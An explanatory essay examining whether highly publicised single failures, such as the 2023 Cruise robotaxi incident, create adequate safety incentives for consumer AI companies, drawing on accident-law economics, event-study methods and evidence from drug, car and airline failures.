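# Do vivid single-incident failures give consumer AI companies adequate safety incentives?

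## What would adequate safety incentives be, and how can a penalty be measured?

A consumer AI company offers AI products that the public uses directly, such as chatbots or robotaxis (taxis with no human driver). Such a company can lose customers, share value, operating permits or its whole business after one well-publicised failure, and some argue that fear of this keeps these companies careful enough. Judging that argument requires a standard for how much care is enough and a way to measure how much a failure harms the company that caused it.

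In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and newspapers around the world carried the story. If a chatbot gave bad advice about medicines to a hundred thousand people over a year, and each suffered about $10,000 of harm in treatment and lost work, the total would be $1 billion, far more than the harm from one crash. Yet nobody would film it, and most of the patients would never connect their illness with the advice.

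The crash was a vivid incident, meaning a single failure with an identifiable victim or striking image that draws wide public attention. The bad advice is statistical harm, which is spread over many small or unnoticed cases and visible only in aggregate data.

A company can be penalized for either kind of failure in three ways. A legal penalty is the damages and settlements it pays through the courts. A regulatory penalty is a fine, recall, restriction or lost permit that a public authority imposes. A reputational penalty is the value the company loses, beyond fines, damages and repair costs, because customers, investors or partners trust it less. The argument from vivid incidents relies heavily on reputational penalties because they don't require an official to act.

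### How much care is enough

Economists of accident law have a standard answer, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out. Let x be what a company spends on care, and p(x) the chance of an incident. The chance falls as spending rises, but each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. If an incident does harm H, the expected cost to society is

x + p(x)H

and the sensible amount of care is whatever makes that sum smallest. The company, left to itself, minimises

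x + p(x)L

where L is everything the company itself loses, all penalties together. Society's sum is smallest where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)H = 1. The company stops where −p′(x)L = 1. If L equals H the two conditions are the same, and a company that wants nothing except profit still chooses the right amount of care. If L is smaller than H, the company stops too early.

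Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 10% to 4%. It prevents $60 million of expected harm a year (6% of $1 billion), so society gains $20 million a year after the cost of the safeguard. A company that would lose only $500 million from the incident would reduce its own expected loss by $30 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it would not buy it. The company would buy the safeguard only if the incident would cost it more than about $667 million, because 6% of that is $40 million.

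An adequate incentive is an expected private loss large enough that the company buys every safeguard worth more to society than it costs. This does not require zero risk or the heaviest possible punishment. If the same company stood to lose $2 billion, it would pay up to $120 million a year for a safeguard that prevents $60 million of harm. Anything it spent above $60 million would be wasted, and Shavell adds that companies facing inflated losses also cut back on worthwhile activities.

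The comparison of L with H holds as it stands under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. But most accident law works by negligence, where a company pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. Suppose a court would treat the $40 million safeguard as due care. A company that skips it faces a 10% chance of losing $500 million, an expected loss of $50 million a year, while one that buys it owes nothing even if the incident happens. The company therefore buys the safeguard, even though L is still half of H.

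That supports modest penalties, but only if the court can tell how careful the company was and knows how careful it should have been. Courts cannot observe some kinds of care, and Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. It may be nearly as difficult to establish how hard a company looked for faults in a model before release. Customers do not apply a negligence rule, and may leave a careful company as well as a careless one.

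In principle, customers could give companies all the safety incentive they need without any liability. If customers can see how risky each company's product is, they add the expected harm to the price when comparing products, and Shavell shows that companies then take the right amount of care. But if customers know only the average risk across the industry, a company cannot charge more for being safer than its rivals, and without liability it spends nothing on care. Pedestrians cannot apply this pressure because they are not buying the product.

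### Harm that nobody traces

The example so far assumes that someone traces every incident to the company responsible, but often no one does. If a company loses $1 billion whenever someone traces a harm to it, but that happens only half the time, its expected loss per incident is $500 million, and it turns down the $40 million safeguard, as before.

The textbook remedy is to raise the penalty to offset the chance of escaping it, so a company that causes harm H and has a probability q of being held to account should lose H/q when it is. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use this reasoning in *Punitive Damages* to argue that courts should ordinarily award damages above the harm done if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A firm that dumps toxic waste at night should therefore pay a multiple of the harm, while one that causes harm in plain view should pay only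 for the harm itself.

The harm in a vivid incident is obvious, so q is close to one. For the bad medical advice, suppose one injured patient in fifty works out what happened and wins compensation, so q is 0.02. The company then pays $20 million for $1 billion of harm. To restore the incentive, each successful patient would have to receive $500,000 for a $10,000 injury.

q might be that low for ordinary reasons. Shavell gives the example of a harm of 100 that would cost the victim 200 to sue over. The victim doesn't sue, so the injurer doesn't take a precaution that costs 1 and would cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%. Causation can also be hard to prove, since courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose an illness strikes three people in a thousand anyway, and bad advice adds one more. The chance that the advice caused any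 given patient's illness is then one in four, so every patient loses in court and lawsuits give the company no reason to remove the risk. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* bases the case for using regulation and lawsuits together on gaps like these and on companies that cannot pay in full (judgment-proof companies).

An outsized penalty for a filmed crash may make up for the small harms that go unpunished when a safeguard reduces both kinds of harm, as better testing across the board would. This is because penalties only need to match the harm on average, not in each case, to lead a company to take enough care. But the outsized penalty gives the company no reason to buy a safeguard that reduces only unnoticed harm. Suppose two safeguards each cost $40 million a year and each prevent $60 million of expected harm. The first prevents filmed incidents,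 for which the company loses twice the harm, so it saves the company $120 million. The second prevents unnoticed harm, for which the company loses only 2% of the harm, so it saves $1.2 million. The company would buy only the first. A single figure for how hard the public punishes failure would not show that the company's incentives are too strong for filmed incidents and too weak for unnoticed harm.

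### Reading a penalty from a share price

All of this needs an estimate of L. Fines and settlements are usually on record, but the cost of lost trust has to be estimated. The usual tool is the event study, which estimates how news affected a company's value from unusual movements in its share price around the time of the news. It assumes that the share price quickly reflects the news. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the procedure, which for a product failure runs roughly as follows.

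1. Fix the event date, meaning the day investors first learned the news, and an event window around it. A common window is the day before, the day itself and the day after. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise keeping it as short as possible.
2. Estimate the expected return. Take a stretch of trading before the window (120 days, say) and fit the line R = α + βM, where R is the share's daily return and M the market's. The slope β measures how strongly the share moves with the market.
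3. Subtract the expected return from the actual return for each day in the window. The difference is the abnormal return. Add up the days.
4. Multiply by what the company was worth before the news. This gives the loss in money.
5. Take away fines, recall costs and liability. What remains is the reputational penalty.

Suppose a company is worth $20 billion, with a β of 1.2 and an α of about zero. Over the window the market falls 1%, so one would expect the share to fall 1.2%. It falls 6.2%. The abnormal return is −5%, or $1 billion. If direct costs come to $400 million, the reputational penalty is $600 million. (For judging whether the incentive is adequate, the number to set against the harm is the full $1 billion. The company does not care which pocket the money leaves by.)

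Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, subtracted fines and compensation from the stock market losses of companies that British financial authorities had disciplined. Over three days, the shares fell on average 1.68% more than expected. Fines equaled 0.15% of company value and compensation 0.12%, which leaves 1.41% as reputational loss.

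The last step can mislead, because any loss the analyst forgets to subtract is counted as reputational. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 US companies that federal authorities pursued for misreporting their finances. Nearly a quarter of the average fall in value corrected prices that the false accounts had inflated, rather than reflecting lost trust. A robotaxi crash could have a similar effect if investors learned from it that the technology worked less well than they had believed. The remaining loss may also include profits from a practice that the regulator has stopped. Armour and colleagues checked for this and found that misconduct that had clearly raised profits led to no larger unexplained losses than other misconduct.

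### Where the method fails

The $600 million in the worked example might be mostly noise, and the true figure might equally be twice as large. The same problem affects headlines about a share-price plunge. If the company's shares normally stray by 2% a day from their expected return, they typically stray by about 3.5% over three days (2% times the square root of three). A gap of at least 5% in either direction would then occur by chance about one time in seven. MacKinlay warns that tests on a single event are "not likely to be useful"; the method is useful when it averages over many.

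Average losses can also mislead. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) measured three-day share price reactions to cyber incidents at listed North American companies from 2012 to 2022. Shares fell 0.89% more than expected on average, and under a conventional test this looked very unlikely to be due to chance. But bad news makes prices more volatile, and shares in similar companies move together, so a hundred incidents contain less independent information than they seem to. After correction for both effects, the average fall was no longer statistically significant. Larger losses remained in some groups, such as health companies.

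Share prices also can't be used to measure the penalty for a company without listed shares, such as OpenAI during the first years of ChatGPT. Researchers must instead use user numbers, lost contracts or the valuations that private investors agree, all of which change slowly and for many reasons. Companies that collapse also drop out of share-price data. In Karpoff and colleagues' sample, share returns were available for only 586 of 1,953 days with regulatory news, and the companies that had left the exchange tended to be the worst performers. Their estimates therefore probably understate the losses.

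Losses at a small unit of a large company are hard to detect in the parent's share price. If a parent worth $2 trillion owns a robotaxi business worth $20 billion, losing the entire business would take 1% off the share price, which is an ordinary day's movement. A flat share price after a robotaxi crash is therefore weak evidence that the crash cost the company nothing.

Other news also makes a penalty harder to measure from share prices. Armour and colleagues began with 341 enforcement cases, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 because the news had leaked beforehand, 7 because the announcement left the compensation open, 3 because the company had changed owners and 5 because other news about the company appeared within a day, leaving 40. When they put nearly all of the 83 back, the average fall in share price shrank from 1.68% to 0.92%. A company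 that launches products every few weeks, among rivals doing the same, has few periods free of other news.

Investors may also have anticipated the risk. If they already put the chance of an incident at 30%, the share price already reflects 30% of the loss, and the fall on the day shows only the other 70%. A drop of $700 million would then mean a loss of $1 billion. A similar pattern appears even in routine earnings news. In MacKinlay's sample of 30 large US companies, shares drifted down by 0.86% in the twenty trading days before disappointing results and fell another 0.68% on the day itself.

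Every estimate of this kind starts from companies that were caught. Karpoff and colleagues compared their 585 cases with the number of companies that had restated their accounts. If every restatement reflected misconduct, the authorities caught about 40% of offenders; if only half did, they caught about 80%. Karpoff and colleagues call these figures very rough and decline to conclude from them how large legal penalties should be. To give the right incentive, the total penalty would have to be two and a half times the harm if the authorities caught 40% of offenders, and one and a quarter times if they caught 80%.

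## How could fear of one disaster make a company careful?

A company can fear a penalty even if the penalty is hard to measure afterwards. A company that sells to the public depends on repeat business, and if one disaster ended that business, it would lose all its future profits. Customers can all leave within days, without waiting for a court or a regulator to act.

If a bad enough crash would destroy a robotaxi company worth $20 billion, a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of such a crash by one percentage point is worth $200 million a year to the owners, whether or not any law requires it. If the crash would do $50 million of harm, the owners have reason to spend far more on preventing it than that harm alone would justify.

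### What a company forfeits

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a threat of this kind is enough. Their model leaves out courts and assumes that managers care only about money. A company promises high quality, buyers can't check before they pay, and the company can save money by delivering something worse. Buyers tell each other everything, so a company that cheats earns extra profit for one period and then loses its high-quality sales for good.

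Let G be the one-time gain from cutting quality, π the yearly profit the company would forfeit, and r the rate at which it discounts the future. A profit of π every year, starting next year, is worth π/r today. In the original model buyers always find out. If they find out only with probability q, the company keeps its promise when

qπ/r > G

Suppose a chatbot company could save $300 million by skipping most of the safety testing on a new model. It earns $100 million a year and discounts at 10%, so its future profits are worth $1 billion. If there is an even chance that customers find out and leave, its expected loss from skipping the testing is $500 million, so it does the testing. If the chance is one in five, the expected loss is $200 million, so it skips the testing. It would also skip the testing at an even chance if it discounted at 25%, because its future profits would then be worth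 only $400 million and the expected loss would be $200 million.

Good information alone doesn't keep a company honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price falls to the cost of production, so a company has no future profit to lose and will cheat even if every buyer will know by next year. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers who want quality must pay more than the competitive price, and they call the extra "protection money". A higher price also increases the gain from cheating, because the company collects the extra on everything it sells before buyers find out. But at an interest rate of 5%, some price will be high enough to deter cheating unless a cheating company can expand its output by more than twenty times.

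These profits attract new companies, which compete by spending money on things, such as advertising, that lose their value if the company's reputation does, so the spending works like collateral. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reaches a similar result for new sellers. A new seller must offer good products cheaply until buyers trust it, and the higher price it charges later is the return on that investment.

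Many AI companies make losses, but they can still forfeit the profit their owners expect. Klein and Leffler note that a company with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest. If the chatbot company makes a profit of $100 million next year and that profit then grows by 5% a year, its future profits are worth $2 billion today, instead of $1 billion without growth.

The arrangement fails if everyone knows when the company will close. In its last year the company has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Buyers foresee this and won't pay for quality that year, so the company has nothing to lose by cheating the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. If buyers know only that the company will close some day, the threat of losing future sales can still work.

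Safety differs from the quality in this model in one important way. Everyone who buys a shoddy product gets a shoddy product, but most people who use an unsafe one come to no harm. A company that cuts safety saves money every year, and in most years nothing happens. Its choice is therefore closer to the earlier care model. It buys a safeguard costing s a year if

Δp × V > s

where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of a publicised disaster and V is the value of the profits that the disaster would destroy. Take the $40 million safeguard that cuts the chance of an incident from 10% to 4%. If an incident would permanently end a business earning $100 million a year, V is $1 billion and the safeguard saves the company $60 million a year, so the company buys it. If customers would all leave but return after two years, V is only about $174 million. The safeguard then saves about $10 million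 a year, and the company does without it. How long customers stay away matters as much as how many leave.

### Why vividness might add to the fear

Two lines of psychological research suggest that a vivid incident would raise both the chance of exposure and the number of customers who leave. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) showed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Participants tended to think that letters such as K are more often the first letter of an English word than the third, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. In fact, the reverse is true. Similarly, someone who has watched a video of a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian may think such crashes are more common than they are.

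Slovic (1987) found in *Perception of Risk* that the public's sense of danger depends heavily on how unfamiliar a hazard is and how much dread it causes, where dread combines lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. It depends much less on expected deaths. He also argued that people read some accidents as signals. A train wreck may kill many people but change little, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it was very expensive for the whole industry because people took it as a warning about a technology they did not understand. AI is new enough that people might read one failure the same way.

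Executives think the same way. A director who has seen a rival lose its business after one crash can imagine the same happening to their own company, and may approve a safety budget that they would have rejected if shown only a table of probabilities. But people who overestimate memorable dangers also underestimate those they can't picture, so the same director may neglect a harm that shows up only in statistics. These studies also measured judgments and attitudes rather than what people bought.

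### Do customers blame a company less for an algorithm's mistake?

In a series of experiments reported in *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) told people about a company's harmful mistake and varied only whether an algorithm or a person had made it. People generally judged the company less harshly when an algorithm was at fault, which is evidence against the argument that fear of one disaster could make an AI company careful.

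In a preliminary study, 403 online participants rated a fictional investment company on scales such as bad to good. Without a mistake, the company scored about the same whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31). After a mistake that lost customers money, it scored 4.55 if an algorithm made the mistake and 3.63 if a manager did. The algorithm's mistake lowered the company's score by about 1.0 points and the manager's by about 1.7. The gap between the two scores after a mistake was a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings varied). The gap was about half as large when 251 people read about a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles with faulty cruise control.

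The difference also affected donations. In one experiment, 157 participants could donate up to $1.50 of their pay to the World Health Organization through a retailer whose fundraising advertisement had blamed Covid on a "Chinese virus". They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In the Fiat Chrysler study, participants thought the algorithm was less able than an employee to intend and act, and therefore less to blame.

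The leniency disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human. The table gives average ratings of the company in four experiments, each with 310 to 400 participants. Higher ratings are more favourable.

| Mistake | Version | Algorithm erred | Person erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses | Ordinary program | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses | Program named Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts shown on Twitter | Ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
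| Offensive posts shown on Twitter | Machine-learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Unsuitable clothes from a stylist | Customer not involved in the choice | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Unsuitable clothes from a stylist | Customer and stylist choose together | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| Unfair university rejections | Error in using test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| Unfair university rejections | Error in judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |

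In the last row people judged the university more harshly for the algorithm's mistake than for the employees'.

A modern chatbot usually has a name, learns from data, talks with its user and gives opinions on subjective matters. When Srinivasan and Abi tested these features one at a time, each removed or reversed the leniency, so there is little reason to expect customers to be lenient with a chatbot company. A robotaxi also relies on machine learning but has fewer of the other features. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and they recorded first reactions to short stories, mostly from paid online participants, so they can't show whether anyone would have stopped using a real product.

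Another experiment suggests that customers may not favour the fixes that work best. After an algorithm's mistake, participants rated Fiat Chrysler at 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more by managers. Srinivasan and Abi advise marketers not to publicise human supervision in such cases. A company that followed customers' reactions would have less reason to add human checks, even where they worked better.

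### Market discipline and the law

The best-known defence of relying on customers to keep companies careful concerns ordinary products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that when a product is widely sold, lawsuits by injured customers often add too little safety to justify their cost. Newspapers and regulators watch such products closely, and large companies have many other sales to protect. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after an E. coli outbreak killed one person, and Audi's American sales fell by 69% within three years amid reports that its cars accelerated on their own.

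Lawsuits cost more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar victims receive. Polinsky and Shavell also reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and found no statistical evidence that liability had made any of them safer.

A company gains from being careful only if care makes punishment less likely. The Tylenol and Audi cases show that customers can punish a company severely, but not that the punishment follows carelessness. A criminal tampered with Tylenol capsules, and a US government study attributed the sudden acceleration of Audi cars to driver error. Tylenol's maker could at least respond with tamper-resistant packaging, but if the drivers were at fault, a more reliable throttle would not have protected Audi from the punishment.

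Goldberg and Zipursky's reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), calls this evidence anecdotal and adds that customers react late. For example, defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that the threats to a company depend on one another. A lawsuit may uncover documents that lead to a news story, and the story may prompt customers and regulators to act. If the lawsuits stopped, market penalties might weaken too. They cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large companies and found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or concern for reputation did. The executives often couldn't tell which changes the law required, however.

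Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, replied that they had never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They also pointed out that their critics had cited no study in which liability reduced accident rates. That is a fair point, but the case for market discipline has a similar gap. A fall in sales after a disaster is evidence of a penalty, but little evidence that fear of the penalty had made products safer beforehand.

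Even Polinsky and Shavell expect little or no market response when harms are small, rare, hard to trace, delayed or concealed. They also accept that market forces don't penalise a company for hurting strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, so they see a stronger case for liability there. These exceptions cover a chatbot's bad medical advice and a robotaxi's injuries to pedestrians.

### The argument applied to AI

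In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control, as electricity did. They write that much of the time "market forces will provide an adequate incentive" for companies to prevent accidents, because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth selling. They want safety regulation to deal with the rest.

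Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where, they write, "Market success has been strongly correlated with safety." They contrast the cautious Waymo, which leads on safety, with Cruise and Uber, which took more risks and lost their robotaxi businesses. They leave open what consequences Tesla will face for its approach. They believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. But four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute Cruise's fall in large part to the loss of its licence, which was a regulatory penalty. They describe regulation's role as small but helpful, but they also call the threat of losing a licence "ever-present". Their example is therefore better evidence for the combined effect of market pressure and licensing than for the effect of market pressure alone. Even if the safest company wins, it only has to be safer than its rivals, and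 that may be less safe than society would want.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some industries have neglected safety. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by cutting safety, because much of the harm fell on others. Social media companies, they say, arguably neglected safety too. When a car crashes, people can usually see which product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds have done. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI products to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They also concede that a company might be large enough to do catastrophic damage before it went bankrupt, so its bankruptcy would be little consolation.

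The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the leading AI companies are in a race. A company has a reason to tolerate errors if doing so lets it build its next model sooner. Even people who care deeply about safety may hurry, because they believe the best protection is for a careful company to reach superintelligence first. In the reputation model, a race raises G, the gain from cutting corners now. It also reduces what a company puts at risk, since a company that expects to lose has little future to protect. oliviahelens also rejects the idea that frequent errors will give enough warning, because "it could only take one case" to cause a disaster.

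This objection is strongest against companies developing the most powerful models. It is weaker against a robotaxi service, whose passengers can see a crash and whose permit depends on a local authority. Racing also need not always favour haste, because a company near the front has more to lose from a disaster that would let a rival take the lead.

### Six conditions

For fear of one disaster to give a company an adequate incentive on its own, six things have to be true.

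1. **The failure is noticed.** A crash in a busy street meets this condition easily, but statistical harm often doesn't.

2. **People trace it to the company.** Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who made what. If they don't, a bad product hurts the reputation of the whole industry, and the company responsible bears only part of the loss. Someone who consulted three chatbots before making a bad decision may blame all of them or none.

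3. **Those who can withdraw money or permission care about it.** Passengers may keep using a robotaxi service that endangers only pedestrians. A regulator can act for the pedestrians, but only if it has the power to suspend the service and is willing to use it.

4. **They have alternatives.** In the reputation model, buyers choose among many similar sellers and can drop one at no cost. A company whose staff have built their work around one AI system can't do that so easily, and a city with a single robotaxi service may hesitate to suspend it.

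5. **The company values its future.** One that is running out of money, or that thinks only the winner of a race will survive, may accept a risk that a secure company would refuse. So may an executive who expects to leave before anything goes wrong.

6. **The loss it can suffer is as large as the harm.** A company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by five percentage points. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year. If the company is worth $20 billion, though, the safeguard protects at most $1 billion a year of its owners' money. They would turn it down even if they were certain that the disaster would be noticed, traced to them and punished with the loss of the whole company.

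## How much value do companies lose after a failure, and does it depend on who was hurt?

Few failures wipe out a company's entire value. Since the 1980s, economists have used event studies to estimate how much value companies lose after product recalls, airline crashes, fraud, pollution and data breaches. Their estimates range from roughly nothing to more than a third of a company's value. The size of the loss seems to depend partly on whether the company harmed people it needed to keep doing business with.

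### Recalled drugs

The best-known estimate for recalls comes from Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). An earlier version, presented at the US Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984), covers 32 recall announcements for drugs and medical devices between 1974 and 1982. Over ten trading days, from four days before the news to five days after it, the makers' shares fell 6.13% more than expected. The direct cost of a recall, mostly the value of the destroyed inventory, averaged 0.53% of the company's value. Shareholders therefore lost about twelve times the direct cost, and prices did not recover over the next fifty trading days.

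Publicity seems to have made the losses larger. The average loss was 3.8% in 14 cases where the *Wall Street Journal* ran no story and the product stayed on the market, 6.4% in 13 cases that the newspaper covered, and 12.2% in five cases where the company withdrew the product indefinitely. The publicized recalls also tended to have higher direct costs, so some of the difference may reflect how serious the defect was. Even a little-noticed recall of a small batch cost a company much more than the batch was worth.

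Jarrell and Peltzman suspected that these losses might exceed the harm the products did. They had detailed legal costs for only one case, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to the deaths of some users. Its maker, A. H. Robins, lost about $150 million of market value when the news broke in 1974. Jarrell and Peltzman added up the company's legal costs to 1982, projected them five years ahead, and got $38 million in 1974 terms. If those costs roughly matched the harm to users, the loss in market value was several times greater than the harm.

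The lawsuits kept growing, however. Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and a court later estimated the claims against it at about $2.5 billion. At the 10% discount rate that Jarrell and Peltzman used, those claims would have been worth roughly $700 million in 1974, nearly five times what shareholders lost at first. Investors learned within days that something was wrong, but they needed more than a decade to learn how much harm the device had done. An early fall in the share price can be a poor guide to the final penalty when injuries emerge slowly.

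### Recalled cars

Car recalls produced a smaller loss, though later researchers disputed this finding. Jarrell and Peltzman studied 116 large recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler from 1967 to 1981. The companies' shares fell 1.60% more than expected over eleven trading days. That loss was about $200 per recalled car in 1981 dollars, while General Motors spent about $35 per recalled car in 1982.

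The study found no link between the size of the loss and the number of cars recalled. It attributed this partly to poor data, since a repair might cost $10 or $1,000 per car. But if investors react to a recall largely regardless of its size, a company has too much reason to avoid small recalls and too little to avoid big ones. If every recall cost a carmaker $140 million, for example, that loss would be seven times the harm from a defect that did $20 million of harm, but only a tenth of the harm from one that did $1.4 billion.

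Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in a reply to Jarrell and Peltzman's paper, also titled *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. After correcting problems in the sample, they found little evidence that shareholders had lost anything. In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) built a separate sample from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. Of 147 major recalls, they kept the 91 that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed. Shares fell around the announcement but rose by 1.11% on the sixth and seventh trading days after it, which Jarrell and Peltzman had left out by stopping at the fifth day.

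| Study | Recalls | Trading days counted | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116 | 1 before to 1 after | −0.81% |
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116 | 5 before to 5 after | −1.60% |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 | 1 before and the day itself | −0.64% |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 | 5 before to 5 after | −1.0% |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 | 5 before to 7 after | +0.1% |

The last two rows add up Bromiley and Marcus's daily figures, and neither total is clearly different from zero. Adding two days turns a loss of 1% into a tiny gain. Bromiley and Marcus suggest that investors may overreact to bad news and then correct themselves, but say the rebound could be an anomaly. A longer window might change the total again, because in *Security price reactions around product recall announcements* (1986), share prices kept reacting for about two months after the first news of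 a recall.

Foreign competition and new pollution rules were already pushing these car companies' shares down, which also complicates the estimate. When Jarrell and Peltzman subtracted each company's average return in periods without a recall, the loss shrank from 1.60% to 1.38%.

More recent evidence gives little support for a large penalty. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, a student thesis by Stephan, examined 201 American car recalls from 1980 to 2016 and found no statistically significant loss over either five or eleven days. The economic consultancy NERA estimated that Mattel's 2007 recalls of Chinese-made toys had a negligible effect on the company's value, although the press covered several of the recalls heavily. The Mattel estimate covers only one company, so it is weak evidence on its own.

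Drug recalls may have cost more because they were rarer. No drug company in the sample had more than two separate recalls in about eight years, while each carmaker had two or three major ones every year. Investors already expect some recalls from a carmaker, and buyers can't avoid recalls by switching carmakers if every carmaker has them. This suggests that a company might lose little from one more failure if its products and its rivals' products already fail often.

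### What the regulator adds to the market's penalty

In Bromiley and Marcus's sample, only the recalls of 1977 and 1978 produced a statistically clear loss. The US car safety regulator was then unusually strict, and carmakers recalled more cars than they built. It's hard to be sure that this strictness caused the losses, because Chrysler was close to bankruptcy and Ford's Pinto was in the news. If it did, the market penalty partly reflected investors' expectations of what the regulator would do next.

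Bromiley and Marcus used the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, to work out whether selling a dangerous car could be profitable. In 1981 dollars, Ford saved $16.5 million to $34.5 million by leaving the tank unchanged on 1.5 million cars, and made another $12.4 million to $20.1 million in profit by selling the car months earlier. Lawsuits cost it $23.6 million to $33.6 million. Without a recall, Ford would have come out $5.3 million to $21 million ahead, even though the regulator had counted 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries.

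A recall would cost between $34 million and about $140 million, including lost sales. If the gain from the defect is small and the recall is expensive, a 4% chance of a recall is enough to make the defect unprofitable, but if the gain is large and the recall is cheaper, the chance has to be above 62%. Whether the defect is profitable depends on how likely the regulator is to act, as well as on lawsuits and lost sales.

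Managers also have to notice a penalty before it can deter them, and an average loss that shows up only in statistical analysis will probably deter few people inside the company. Share prices rose on about four of every ten recall announcement days, and on 64% of announcement days the *Wall Street Journal* carried other news about the company. Bromiley and Marcus conclude that a manager who had seen only a handful of recalls would see no pattern of losses and might even decide that investors didn't mind.

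A company can have a lot of reputation to lose and still take too little care. Jovanovic (2021), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, modeled a company whose prices and value drop after each recall and then climb until the next one. He estimated that reputation makes up 8.3% of a company's value. Yet the total benefit to buyers and sellers in the model was only 26% of what it would be if companies took the ideal amount of care, though the exact figure depends on the model.

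### Airline crashes

Airline crashes are among the most vivid failures, and most of the victims are customers. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) studied serious accidents at U.S. airlines between 1960 and 1985. Shareholders lost about 1% of the airline's value on average, which was statistically significant but far less than the harm a crash does. For an airline worth $1 billion, a 1% loss is $10 million, while a crash that kills 100 people does at least $100 million of harm if society values each life at even $1 million.

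Part of the gap comes from insurance, because the insurer pays most of the compensation and replaces the aircraft. The airline bears those costs only if its premiums rise afterwards. Borenstein and Zimmerman also found that crashes had little or no effect on passenger demand before the US government deregulated the industry in 1978. For the period after deregulation, they found weak evidence that passengers avoided the airline after a crash.

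An average over all crashes combines those caused by the airline's mistakes, such as pilot error or bad maintenance, with those caused by things outside its control. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) separated the two in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* and found that airlines lost a significant share of their value after crashes they were to blame for, but not after the others.

Separating crashes that were the airline's fault from those that weren't tests the reputation theory, because any crash costs the airline money. It loses an aircraft, cancels flights, deals with grieving families and reporters, and may lose passengers who become afraid of flying. If these costs explained the fall in the share price, the price should fall after both kinds of crash. But if customers and investors are judging how safe the airline is, it should fall mainly after crashes that reveal a fault in the airline. Mitchell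 and Maloney's result fits the second explanation.

The difference between the two groups isn't purely a loss of trust, because a court is likely to award more against a careless airline and an insurer has more reason to raise its premium. Investors must also judge fault from early reports, since official investigators usually take months to settle the cause. Despite these limits, this is some of the best evidence that investors can tell carelessness from bad luck, an ability the argument from vivid incidents depends on.

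Investors have little other information, because crashes are so rare. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, points out that one extra accident in five years can greatly increase a typical airline's accident rate. Differences between airlines' rates therefore mostly reflect luck. An investigation that finds worn parts or poorly trained pilots is much more informative than the crash count. Investors could not judge a company this way if nobody investigated its failures.

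Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, are less convinced that share prices reward safety. They also found large price movements after accidents, but attribute them to investors treating airline shares as short-term bets. They believe the costs give airlines no direct motive to become safer, so the government still has to monitor them.

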